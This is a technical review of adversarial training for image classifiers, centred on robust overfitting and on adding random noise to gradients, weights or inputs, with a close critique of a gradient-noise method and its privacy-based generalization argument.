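# Random noise as a regulariser against robust overfitting in adversarial training

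## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and where noise can enter

Adversarial training trains a neural network to classify inputs correctly even after an attacker has altered them slightly. Image classifiers need it because a change too small for a person to notice can change the predicted class. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. At every step, adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current network and trains on them instead of the original images. If training runs long enough, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones, a problem known as robust overfitting. One family of remedies adds random noise to the gradients, the weights or the inputs during training. These remedies are appealing first because adding noise takes little computation.

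### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i).$$

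The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the change $\delta_i$, no larger than the attack radius $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, so the usual radius of 8/255 allows each pixel to move by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Mądry and colleagues wrote the outer minimisation in terms of the expected loss over all possible data. A training run can only minimise the average loss over its $n$ examples, and robust overfitting occurs when that average poorly approximates the expectation.

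One training step on a batch $B$ of examples runs in this order:

1. Attack the inputs. With the weights fixed, start each $\delta$ at a random point inside the radius and repeat $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)$ several times, where $\eta$ is the attack's step size. This is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack for the $\ell_\infty$ norm; the clipping is the projection.
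2. Compute the weight gradient at the attacked inputs, $g_t = \nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_t)$, where $L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$ and the $\delta_i$ stay fixed.
3. Update the weights, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha g_t$, with learning rate $\alpha$.

The second step needs justification because the worst $\delta_i$ itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem provides this for continuously differentiable functions, showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. Common network components break the smoothness condition, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. The loss on adversarial examples dropped steadily during training. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final loss values clustered tightly, which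 led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered them, and it means little unless the attack is named. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one.

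The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. Theoretical work usually defines it using loss instead. *Does Order Matter* (2026), for example, defines it as the expected loss under attack minus the average loss under attack on the training sample. The order of subtraction is reversed because lower loss is better, so under both definitions a large positive gap means that the model is much less robust on new data than on its training data.

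Evaluating a network with PGD can overstate its robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to two causes. With a fixed step size, the attack's loss soon plateaus, and where the network is very confident, the usual cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient for the attack to follow. They demonstrated the confidence problem by dividing one network's output scores by a constant, which left every decision unchanged but took PGD from nearly useless to effective.

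Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 published models, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack has since become the common standard for evaluation. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank models, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*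 (2022) describes that leaderboard as covering more than 120 defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack.

Testing the robustness of networks that remain random at test time requires a modified attack. Croce and Hein averaged the attack's gradient over 20 runs for each step, and seven of the nine randomised models they tested scored more than 10 points below their reported robust accuracy. If noise is used only during training, the finished network is deterministic and can be tested with standard AutoAttack.

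### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named robust overfitting and showed how general it is. Their main CIFAR-10 experiment trained a large network (a Wide ResNet) for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, against a ten-step PGD attack with radius 8/255. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training set kept falling. Clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

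The same pattern appeared on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error during training and "last" is the average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Attack norm and radius | Best robust error | Last robust error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
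| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

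The ImageNet rows call for some caution because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train models that others had released, and the error fluctuated heavily from epoch to epoch. They also give three different radii for the $\ell_2$ attack (76/255, 128/255 and 3). The radius of 3 matches their description of the training set-up.

The timing suggests that the learning rate plays a role, but the cut alone doesn't explain the overfitting. On SVHN, where training started at a rate ten times lower, robust error began to rise before any cut. Smoother schedules gave smoother error curves, but the error still rose eventually, and their best checkpoints were worse than the best one under the abrupt schedule. Larger networks also overfit. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error to 41.8% and the last to 48.8%, still a rise of 7 points.

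Early stopping, which keeps the model from the point where robust accuracy on held-out data peaks, recovered nearly everything. With 1,000 training images set aside for validation, a smaller network (a ResNet-18) reached 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on that network, each at its best setting, and trained to the end:

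- Penalties on the size of the weights did worst. The $\ell_1$ penalty ended at 53.0%. For the $\ell_2$ penalty the paper gives 55.2% in one place and 51.4% in another, and both are well above early stopping.
- Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, ended at 48.8%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, at 49.1%.
- Half a million additional images with machine-made labels brought the average to 47.1%, but the error swung by almost 10 points between epochs. Combined with early stopping, the extra data gave 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

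Strong weight penalties completely closed the gap between training and test robustness by making the network less robust on both training and test data. A narrower gap alone therefore does not show that a method improves test robustness. This comparison did not include noise on the gradients, weights or inputs.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of existing methods. TRADES, a training loss that balances clean against robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial advance over plain PGD training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% by stopping plain PGD training early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last checkpoint therefore attributes to the method a gain that early stopping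 alone can produce. Studies of noise need to report the best and last checkpoints for both the noise method and the baseline, and preferably AutoAttack results as well. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.42% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model from Rice and colleagues with a reported figure of 58%.

The severity of robust overfitting depends on the attack radius. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained CIFAR-10 models at several $\ell_\infty$ radii and found mild robust overfitting at 2/255, progressively more up to 8/255, and less beyond that. Robust accuracy fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last for a radius of 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% for 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% for 16/255. The drop shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.2, but the best accuracy is also lower at larger radii. As a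 share of the best accuracy, the drop is 11%, 12% and 10%, so these results are little evidence that large radii prevent robust overfitting.

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. It occurs in training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that saves computation by taking a single large step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, coined the term for a network that still resists the one-step attack used in training but has no defence against PGD. One of their networks had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Starting the attack from a random point prevented the collapse in their main experiment, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that this fails at larger radii. The problem persists in some newer one-step methods, and *SORA* (2026) reports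 0.00% robust accuracy for one of them at a radius of 16/255. Rice and colleagues distinguish the two failures by running a stronger attack on the training images, which immediately exposes catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and shows only on new data. Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not necessarily prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step enough to prevent the collapse, robust test error still rose slowly from 53.7% to 59.8%.

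### Three places for noise

Random noise can be added to three quantities in the training step above: the gradient, the weights and the input. Where it is added determines how long it lasts.

Gradient noise enters between the second and third steps, after the gradient and before the update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,(g_t + \xi_t), \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The noise $\xi_t$ stays in the weights after the update, so the next step starts from the displaced position. At a constant learning rate, $T$ steps add a random displacement with standard deviation $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{T}$ to each weight, though later gradients may partly correct it. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, adapted this form from differentially private training, which also clips each example's gradient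 to a maximum length before adding the noise.

Weight noise shifts the weights while the gradient is being computed and then disappears:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_t + \zeta_t), \qquad \zeta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The update starts from $\theta_t$, not from $\theta_t + \zeta_t$, so the noise affects it only by changing the gradient. For small noise, this change is approximately $H\zeta_t$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The same draw therefore alters the update a great deal where the loss surface curves sharply, and not at all where the gradient is constant.

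Input noise changes the image from which the attack starts:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x_i + \nu_i + \delta_i),\, y_i), \qquad \nu_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Some methods draw $\nu_i$ from a uniform distribution instead. An image gets a new $\nu_i$ each time it comes up in training. Ordinary PGD training already contains a little input noise, because the attack starts from a random point. Clipping keeps the combined perturbation from the random start and the attack within the radius $\epsilon$. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), the one-step method N-FGSM drops this clipping and enlarges the perturbation, so the network also trains on inputs outside the radius.

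All three kinds of noise add very little computation compared with the attack. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about the same work as computing the weight gradient. A ten-step attack plus the weight update therefore takes eleven pairs of passes per batch, compared with one in ordinary training. Using the same speed-up techniques in both runs, Wong and colleagues measured training times on CIFAR-10 of 68.8 minutes with a seven-step attack and 12.3 minutes with one step from a random start. Noise on the gradient or the weights needs one random number per weight, about eleven million per batch for a ResNet-18, and input noise needs 3,072 per CIFAR-10 image. By comparison, a single forward pass takes hundreds of millions of multiplications per image. Choosing $\sigma$ takes more computation than generating the noise, because each candidate value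 needs its own adversarial training run.

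## Gaussian noise added to the gradient

Kulynych and colleagues used ordinary PGD adversarial training but added the Gaussian noise $\xi_t$ to the weight gradient just before each update, which takes one extra line of code. The only new setting is the standard deviation $\sigma$. Because the noise has mean zero, it doesn't change the average update from a given set of weights, but each draw alters the course of training by shifting the weights used to compute the next attack and the next gradient.

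### From private training to noise alone

The method is a cut-down version of DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), a standard algorithm for training networks on sensitive data. Differential privacy is a guarantee that replacing one training example barely changes the probability of any training outcome. DP-SGD achieves it with these steps:

1. Include each training example in the batch independently, with the same small probability.
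2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example and shrink it to length $C$ if it is longer, $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \|g_i\|/C)$. This is the clipping step.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
4. Update the weights with the result.

Kulynych and colleagues write the noise as added to the average gradient. Many implementations add it to the sum of the gradients before dividing by the batch size, so the same $\sigma$ leaves much less noise in the average.

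The privacy guarantee needs both clipping and noise. Clipping limits each example's contribution to the sum to at most $C$, and noise in proportion to $C$ then hides a contribution of that size. Without clipping, an unusual example could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Kulynych and colleagues dropped the clipping because they wanted a regulariser and did not need privacy, and because private models often have lower test accuracy. They acknowledge that noise alone has no general theoretical guarantee. The proof that privacy limits the robust generalization gap applies to DP-SGD but not to the simplified method.

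Dropping the clipping saves memory and time, because ordinary training computes only the average gradient of a batch, whereas clipping needs each example's gradient separately. It also avoids distorting the average, since clipping reduces the influence of the examples with the largest gradients. With the cross-entropy loss, these tend to be examples that the network misclassifies. In adversarial training, the misclassified examples are the images on which the attack succeeded, so clipping would weaken training where it is most needed.

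Kulynych and colleagues did not compare adversarial training with and without clipping. Their nearest comparison is on group robustness, which aims for high accuracy on the group of examples the model handles worst. All three methods below sample small groups more often. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Clipping and noise | Noise only | $\ell_2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
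| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 86.0 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 82.5 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| iNaturalist (animals and plants) | 51.4 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 70.4 | 71.9 | 64.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.3 | 70.8 | 70.4 |

Noise alone did better than clipping with noise on three of the five datasets, including by almost 20 points on iNaturalist. Most of the other differences are too small to rank the methods. Kulynych and colleagues warn that some validation and test sets are small, and that validation and test accuracy differed by up to 5 points.

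*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) combined adversarial training with the full private algorithm on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), with privacy parameters $\epsilon_{DP}$ of 3.8 and 8. Private adversarial training ended with a higher loss than ordinary training, private training or adversarial training alone. The full algorithm therefore makes an already difficult optimisation problem harder, which is another reason to try the noise without the clipping.

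### Earlier uses and Langevin dynamics

Gradient noise was already in use in ordinary training, originally for a different purpose. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, used it to train networks that gradient descent otherwise struggled with. With this technique alone, they could train a fully connected network of 20 layers from a poor starting point. They suspected that the noise gives the model more chances to escape one local minimum and find another. According to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016), their noise had a variance that shrank with the step number $t$,

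$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{a}{(1+t)^{\gamma}},$$

where $a$ sets the initial variance and $\gamma$ the speed of the decay.

This schedule makes the noise strongest at the start of training, before the network has reached a good region, and weakest late in training, when robust overfitting appears. Kulynych and colleagues describe a single $\sigma$ for each model and no decay. The decaying noise can still be larger than theirs throughout training. For example, with $a = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.55$, its standard deviation falls from 0.1 to about 0.0045 after 78,000 steps, or 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. This final value is nine times the level that gave Kulynych and colleagues their best result.

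*Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021) describes gradient noise as a well-known technique for improving generalisation. The paper studies stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. It proves that in very deep networks, the effect of stochastic depth on the gradient approaches Gaussian noise. Some established regularisers may therefore work partly by adding gradient noise indirectly.

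Even without these methods, the gradient is noisy because each batch is a random sample of the training set. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) models how this sampling noise spreads the weights during adversarial training. In its model, each update transforms the existing spread and the sampling noise adds to it. Sampling noise is strongest in directions where the examples' gradients differ most, and it fades as the network fits all its training examples and their gradients shrink. Added Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, and its strength doesn't depend on how well the network fits.

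Physicists have a standard model for this kind of motion, Langevin dynamics, which describes a particle that slides downhill while random collisions knock it about. In discrete steps, with a loss $L$ as the landscape and a temperature $\tau$ that sets the strength of the collisions, it reads

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\alpha\tau}\; z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

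If the steps are small and the process runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights near a point $\theta$ becomes proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/\tau}$. The weights then spend most of their time in regions that combine low loss with large volume, so a wide valley attracts them more than a narrow one of the same depth. Gradient noise moves each weight by $\alpha\sigma$ per step, and setting this equal to $\sqrt{2\alpha\tau}$ gives

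$$\tau = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The temperature depends on the learning rate as well as on $\sigma$. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at a fixed $\sigma$ cuts the temperature tenfold, but an algorithm designed to sample from the Langevin distribution would increase $\sigma$ to compensate. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting sets in shortly after the first learning rate cut, and so shortly after the temperature drops if $\sigma$ is fixed.

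The match with Langevin dynamics is only approximate. The formula for the final distribution assumes exact gradients of a fixed loss and enough training time for the starting point to stop mattering. Adversarial training uses random batches, its attack changes along with the weights, and it stops after a limited number of epochs. Langevin dynamics therefore gives a reason to expect that noise will favour wide valleys, but it doesn't prove that this happens in adversarial training or that wide valleys are more robust on new data.

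### How large the noise is

A worked example shows what $\sigma = 0.0005$ means for a network with 11 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18. The noise vector has length

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.0005 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.66,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the whole weight vector a random distance of about 0.17. An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 has 390 steps. Ignoring momentum and weight decay, the noise moves each weight over one epoch by a random amount with standard deviation

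$$0.1 \times 0.0005 \times \sqrt{390} \approx 0.001.$$

Momentum, which carries part of each update over into later ones, would increase this about tenfold at the common setting of 0.9.

For comparison, a widely used initialisation rule gives each weight a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to the unit. In the largest layers of a ResNet-18, $m$ is 4,608, so a typical initial weight is about 0.02. One epoch of noise therefore moves a weight by about 5% of that size. Over 100 epochs at the same learning rate, the random displacement would reach 0.01, or half of a typical initial weight, if the gradient and weight decay did not pull it back. Another 50 epochs at a tenth of the learning rate would add only about 0.0007. Under the schedule that Rice and colleagues used, nearly all the random movement would occur before robust overfitting begins.

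The size of the gradient varies during training and between networks, so a length of 1 serves here as a round reference value. Kulynych and colleagues also clipped gradients to this length in most of their private training runs. The noise vector is longer than a batch gradient of length 1, but training still works because the noise is spread over 11 million directions. Along the direction of the gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0005, or one two-thousandth of the gradient's length.

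The noise is much larger relative to the influence of a single image. An image appears once per epoch and contributes 1/128 of its batch's average gradient, or about 0.008 if its own gradient has length 1. Along that same direction, the noise from all 390 steps in an epoch adds up to $0.0005 \times \sqrt{390} \approx 0.010$, before multiplying both figures by the learning rate. Noise at this level therefore hardly disturbs what the whole batch has in common, but it is about as large as one image's contribution in an epoch. That would plausibly make it harder for the network to memorise individual images. It would not prevent memorisation, because the effect of an image that pushes the weights in the same direction every epoch grows in proportion to the number of epochs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

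The same kind of estimate shows why more noise soon does damage. Near a minimum where the loss is approximately quadratic, the noise pushes the weights away from the minimum and the gradient pulls them back. Once the two balance, the noise in each curved direction raises the average loss by about $\alpha\sigma^2/4$, regardless of how sharply that direction curves. For 11 million directions and a learning rate of 0.1, the total increase is 0.07 at $\sigma = 0.0005$ and 27.5 at $\sigma = 0.01$. The second figure cannot be realistic, since random guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. Many directions are too flat to reach the balance, and the quadratic approximation fails far from the minimum. But the added loss grows with the square of $\sigma$, so raising $\sigma$ twentyfold makes it 400 times as large.

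### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius 8/255. They varied $\sigma$ from 0, which is ordinary adversarial training, to 0.01, and compared the results with early stopping. They plotted robust accuracy on the training and test images but did not publish a table of exact values.

Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient reduced the robust generalization gap from about 30 percentage points to below 10 at every noise level tested. At $\sigma = 0.0005$, it also raised robust test accuracy to a level comparable to that of early stopping. Larger amounts of noise lowered robust test accuracy.

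The gap between training and test robust accuracy shrank by more than 20 points, but test robust accuracy can't have risen by nearly as much. It only reached the level of early stopping, and in the main CIFAR-10 experiment by Rice and colleagues, the best checkpoint was 8.2 points better than the last. If early stopping gained a similar amount here, more than half of the narrowing came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. A regulariser is meant to make the training set harder to fit, but this means the threefold reduction in the gap overstates the benefit on new data.

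The description of the experiment leaves out much of what another researcher would need to repeat it. The section on the method refers to Appendix D for details, but that appendix covers only the algorithms for group robustness. Appendix E.6 gives the dataset, the network, the radius and the range of $\sigma$. The paper does not report the following for this experiment:

- the number of epochs, the batch size, and the learning rate and its schedule;
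- the number of PGD steps in training, and the attack used for the final evaluation;
- clean accuracy;
- robust accuracy under AutoAttack;
- results from repeated runs with different random seeds;
- results on any other dataset, network or radius.

Kulynych and colleagues released their code, which may clarify some of the training details. The most important is the learning rate, because the effect of a given $\sigma$ depends on it. In their group-robustness experiments on images, they used a learning rate of 0.001 and tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 1, all larger than the best value in the adversarial experiment, 0.0005. Without the learning rate for that experiment, readers can't tell how far the noise moves the weights or use the 0.0005 figure to choose $\sigma$ for a different training set-up.

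A reduction of 20 points at every noise level is too large and consistent to be an accident of one training run. The gain in test accuracy is less certain. The paper highlights it at one noise level and gives no estimate of the variation between runs, and evaluating with PGD alone could overstate it. The paper also does not report clean accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the noise made the network worse on unaltered images.

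The experiment also doesn't test whether noise adds anything to early stopping. Training with noise and stopping at the best validation accuracy might beat early stopping alone, or it might give no further gain because both methods prevent the same overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that no single remedy they tried improved significantly on early stopping, and gradient noise fits that pattern, since it reaches about the same level. Early stopping needs one training run and some held-out images, while the noise method needs several runs to find $\sigma$. On this evidence, there is little practical reason to replace early stopping with gradient noise. The main advantage of noise would be that a model could train to the end without getting worse.

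### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment, although a failed attempt could easily have gone unreported. Kulynych and colleagues suggested testing on ImageNet next, but nobody seems to have done so by October 2026.

Gradient noise has continued to appear in work on other kinds of generalization. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it in an optimiser for domain generalization, the training of models to work on kinds of data they have not seen. The noise for each weight has a scale of $1 - \tanh(1/s^2)$, where $s^2$ is a variance that the optimiser tracks for that weight. The method is described as adding less noise to weights with high variance, but the formula as printed does the opposite, since it approaches 1 as the variance grows and 0 as it shrinks. The optimiser also rescales gradients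 and randomly sets some of them to zero, so its overall performance would be weak evidence about the effect of the noise alone.

Several studies have tested whether DP-SGD makes networks more robust without any adversarial training. The most favourable results come from *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022), which compared private and ordinary image classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ PGD. The ordinary model had 94.3% clean and 53.6% robust accuracy, while a private one with $\epsilon_{DP} = 8$ had 91.2% and 71.1%. Stronger privacy, which requires more noise if the rest of the training stays the same, gave slightly worse results, with 89.9% clean and 68.9% robust accuracy at $\epsilon_{DP} = 2$. Robustness also depended on choosing a suitable clipping length and learning rate. These results suggest that the clipping or the learning rate may explain more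 of the gain than the noise does. If so, they offer little support for a method that keeps the noise and drops the clipping.

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion on CIFAR-10, in an experiment that trained only the network's fully connected layers. The DP-SGD model had 70.1% test accuracy, against 81.3% for ordinary training. Because this gap would make a direct comparison of accuracy under attack uninformative, the paper instead measured the distance from the images to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The DP-SGD model's boundaries were closer to the images and more sharply curved, which suggests that smaller perturbations could change its predictions.

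A theoretical analysis reaches a similar conclusion. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) bounds the loss under attack for small networks trained with DP-SGD and finds that the noise added for privacy can make them more vulnerable. In that setting, the noise interferes with learning from clean images. In adversarial training, the gradient itself pushes the network towards robustness, so the balance between useful signal and noise could differ. The CIFAR-10 curves suggest that a small enough $\sigma$ leaves that signal intact.

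## The privacy argument: noise limits what one example can change

Kulynych and colleagues arrived at gradient noise through a theorem about privacy. Private training limits how much any single example can change the model. The model therefore can't do much better on an image just because it trained on that image, and its behaviour on training images should carry over to new ones. In robust overfitting it doesn't carry over, so limiting the influence of each example looks like a direct remedy. The argument has four steps:

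1. Differentially private training is stable, meaning that replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by only a limited amount.
2. Stable training has distributional generalization, meaning that every measurement of the model on a scale from 0 to 1 has nearly the same average on training data as on new data.
3. Whether the model withstands an attack on a given example is a measurement of this kind.
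4. The robust generalization gap is therefore small.

This reasoning holds for any private training algorithm, but it does not establish how small the guaranteed gap is or how much of the argument still applies without clipping.

### Definitions and proof

Let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the model that training on a dataset $S$ produces. It is random because the initial weights, the batches and the added noise are random. Let $S$ and $S'$ be any two datasets of $n$ examples that differ in one example. Training is $(\epsilon_{DP}, \delta_{DP})$-differentially private if, for every set $K$ of possible models,

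$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S)\in K] \le e^{\epsilon_{DP}}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S')\in K] + \delta_{DP}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{DP}$ limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and $\delta_{DP}$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Total-variation stability limits only their difference. Training is $\beta$-stable if

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S)\in K] \le \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S')\in K] + \beta.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the replaced example has no effect on the distribution of models, and $\beta = 1$ allows any effect.

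Distributional generalization concerns measurements $\phi(z;\theta)$ that take an example $z=(x,y)$ and a model's weights $\theta$ and return a number between 0 and 1. Training has $\beta$-distributional generalization if every such $\phi$ satisfies

$$\Big|\;\mathbb{E}_{S,\,z\sim S}\;\phi(z;\mathcal{A}(S)) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S,\,z\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\phi(z;\mathcal{A}(S))\;\Big| \le \beta,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the data come from. On the left $z$ is a random training example, and on the right it is a new one. Ordinary generalization requires this closeness only for the loss.

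For robust accuracy, $\phi$ is 1 if the model still classifies the example correctly after the attack and 0 otherwise. The attack may use the model's weights, as PGD does, because $\phi$ may depend on $\theta$ in any way. It can also be AutoAttack or an attack with a larger radius than the one used in training. The argument does not cover the average cross-entropy loss under attack, because that loss has no upper limit.

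Theorem 2.5 of Kulynych and colleagues states that $\beta$-stable training has $\beta$-distributional generalization. To prove it, draw $n-1$ examples $S^-$ and two further examples $z$ and $z'$, all independently from $\mathcal{D}$, and train on $S^-$ together with $z$. For this model, $z$ is a typical training example and $z'$ a typical new one. Now train again with $z'$ in place of $z$, but keep measuring at $z$. Stability limits the change in the average:

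$$\mathbb{E}\,\phi(z;\mathcal{A}(S^-\cup\{z\})) \le \mathbb{E}\,\phi(z;\mathcal{A}(S^-\cup\{z'\})) + \beta.$$

The model on the right was not trained on $z$. Since $z$ and $z'$ come from the same distribution, swapping their names turns the right-hand average into the test average. The same argument in reverse gives the opposite inequality, so the two averages differ by at most $\beta$.

The proof does not depend on adversarial training or the network's architecture. It also limits the gap but not the accuracy. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable and has no expected gap, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

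The theorem is also limited because it averages over datasets and training runs. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial algorithm whose training error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while its test error is always near one half, so the average gap is zero. Low training error in a single run would then not indicate low test error. Stability rules this out for large datasets, because the expected absolute gap is at most $4\beta$ if $n \ge 2/\beta^2$. But because of the factor of four, this bound guarantees an expected absolute gap of at most 10 percentage points only when $\beta \le 0.025$.

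### How much stability a privacy guarantee provides

The simplest way to turn privacy into stability uses the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1. Replacing $e^{\epsilon_{DP}}\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S')\in K]$ by $\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S')\in K] + e^{\epsilon_{DP}} - 1$ in the definition gives

$$\beta = e^{\epsilon_{DP}} - 1 + \delta_{DP}.$$

Proposition 2.6 of Kulynych and colleagues improves this to

$$\beta = \frac{e^{\epsilon_{DP}} - 1 + 2\delta_{DP}}{e^{\epsilon_{DP}} + 1}.$$

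Their proof imagines an observer who sees the trained model and guesses whether it came from $S$ or $S'$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the two possible mistakes. Privacy implies that $p + e^{\epsilon_{DP}} q \ge 1-\delta_{DP}$ and that $e^{\epsilon_{DP}} p + q \ge 1-\delta_{DP}$. Adding these inequalities gives

$$p + q \ge \frac{2(1-\delta_{DP})}{e^{\epsilon_{DP}}+1}.$$

For the best possible guess, $p+q$ equals one minus the largest difference in probability between the two distributions of models, so subtracting the right-hand side from 1 gives the formula.

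No general formula can give a tighter bound, because some mechanisms reach this one. One such mechanism reports a secret bit correctly with probability $e^{\epsilon_{DP}}/(e^{\epsilon_{DP}}+1)$ and flips it otherwise. At $\epsilon_{DP}=1$, it reports a 1 with probability 73% if the bit is 1 and 27% if it is 0, and the difference of 46 points is exactly the maximum the formula allows.

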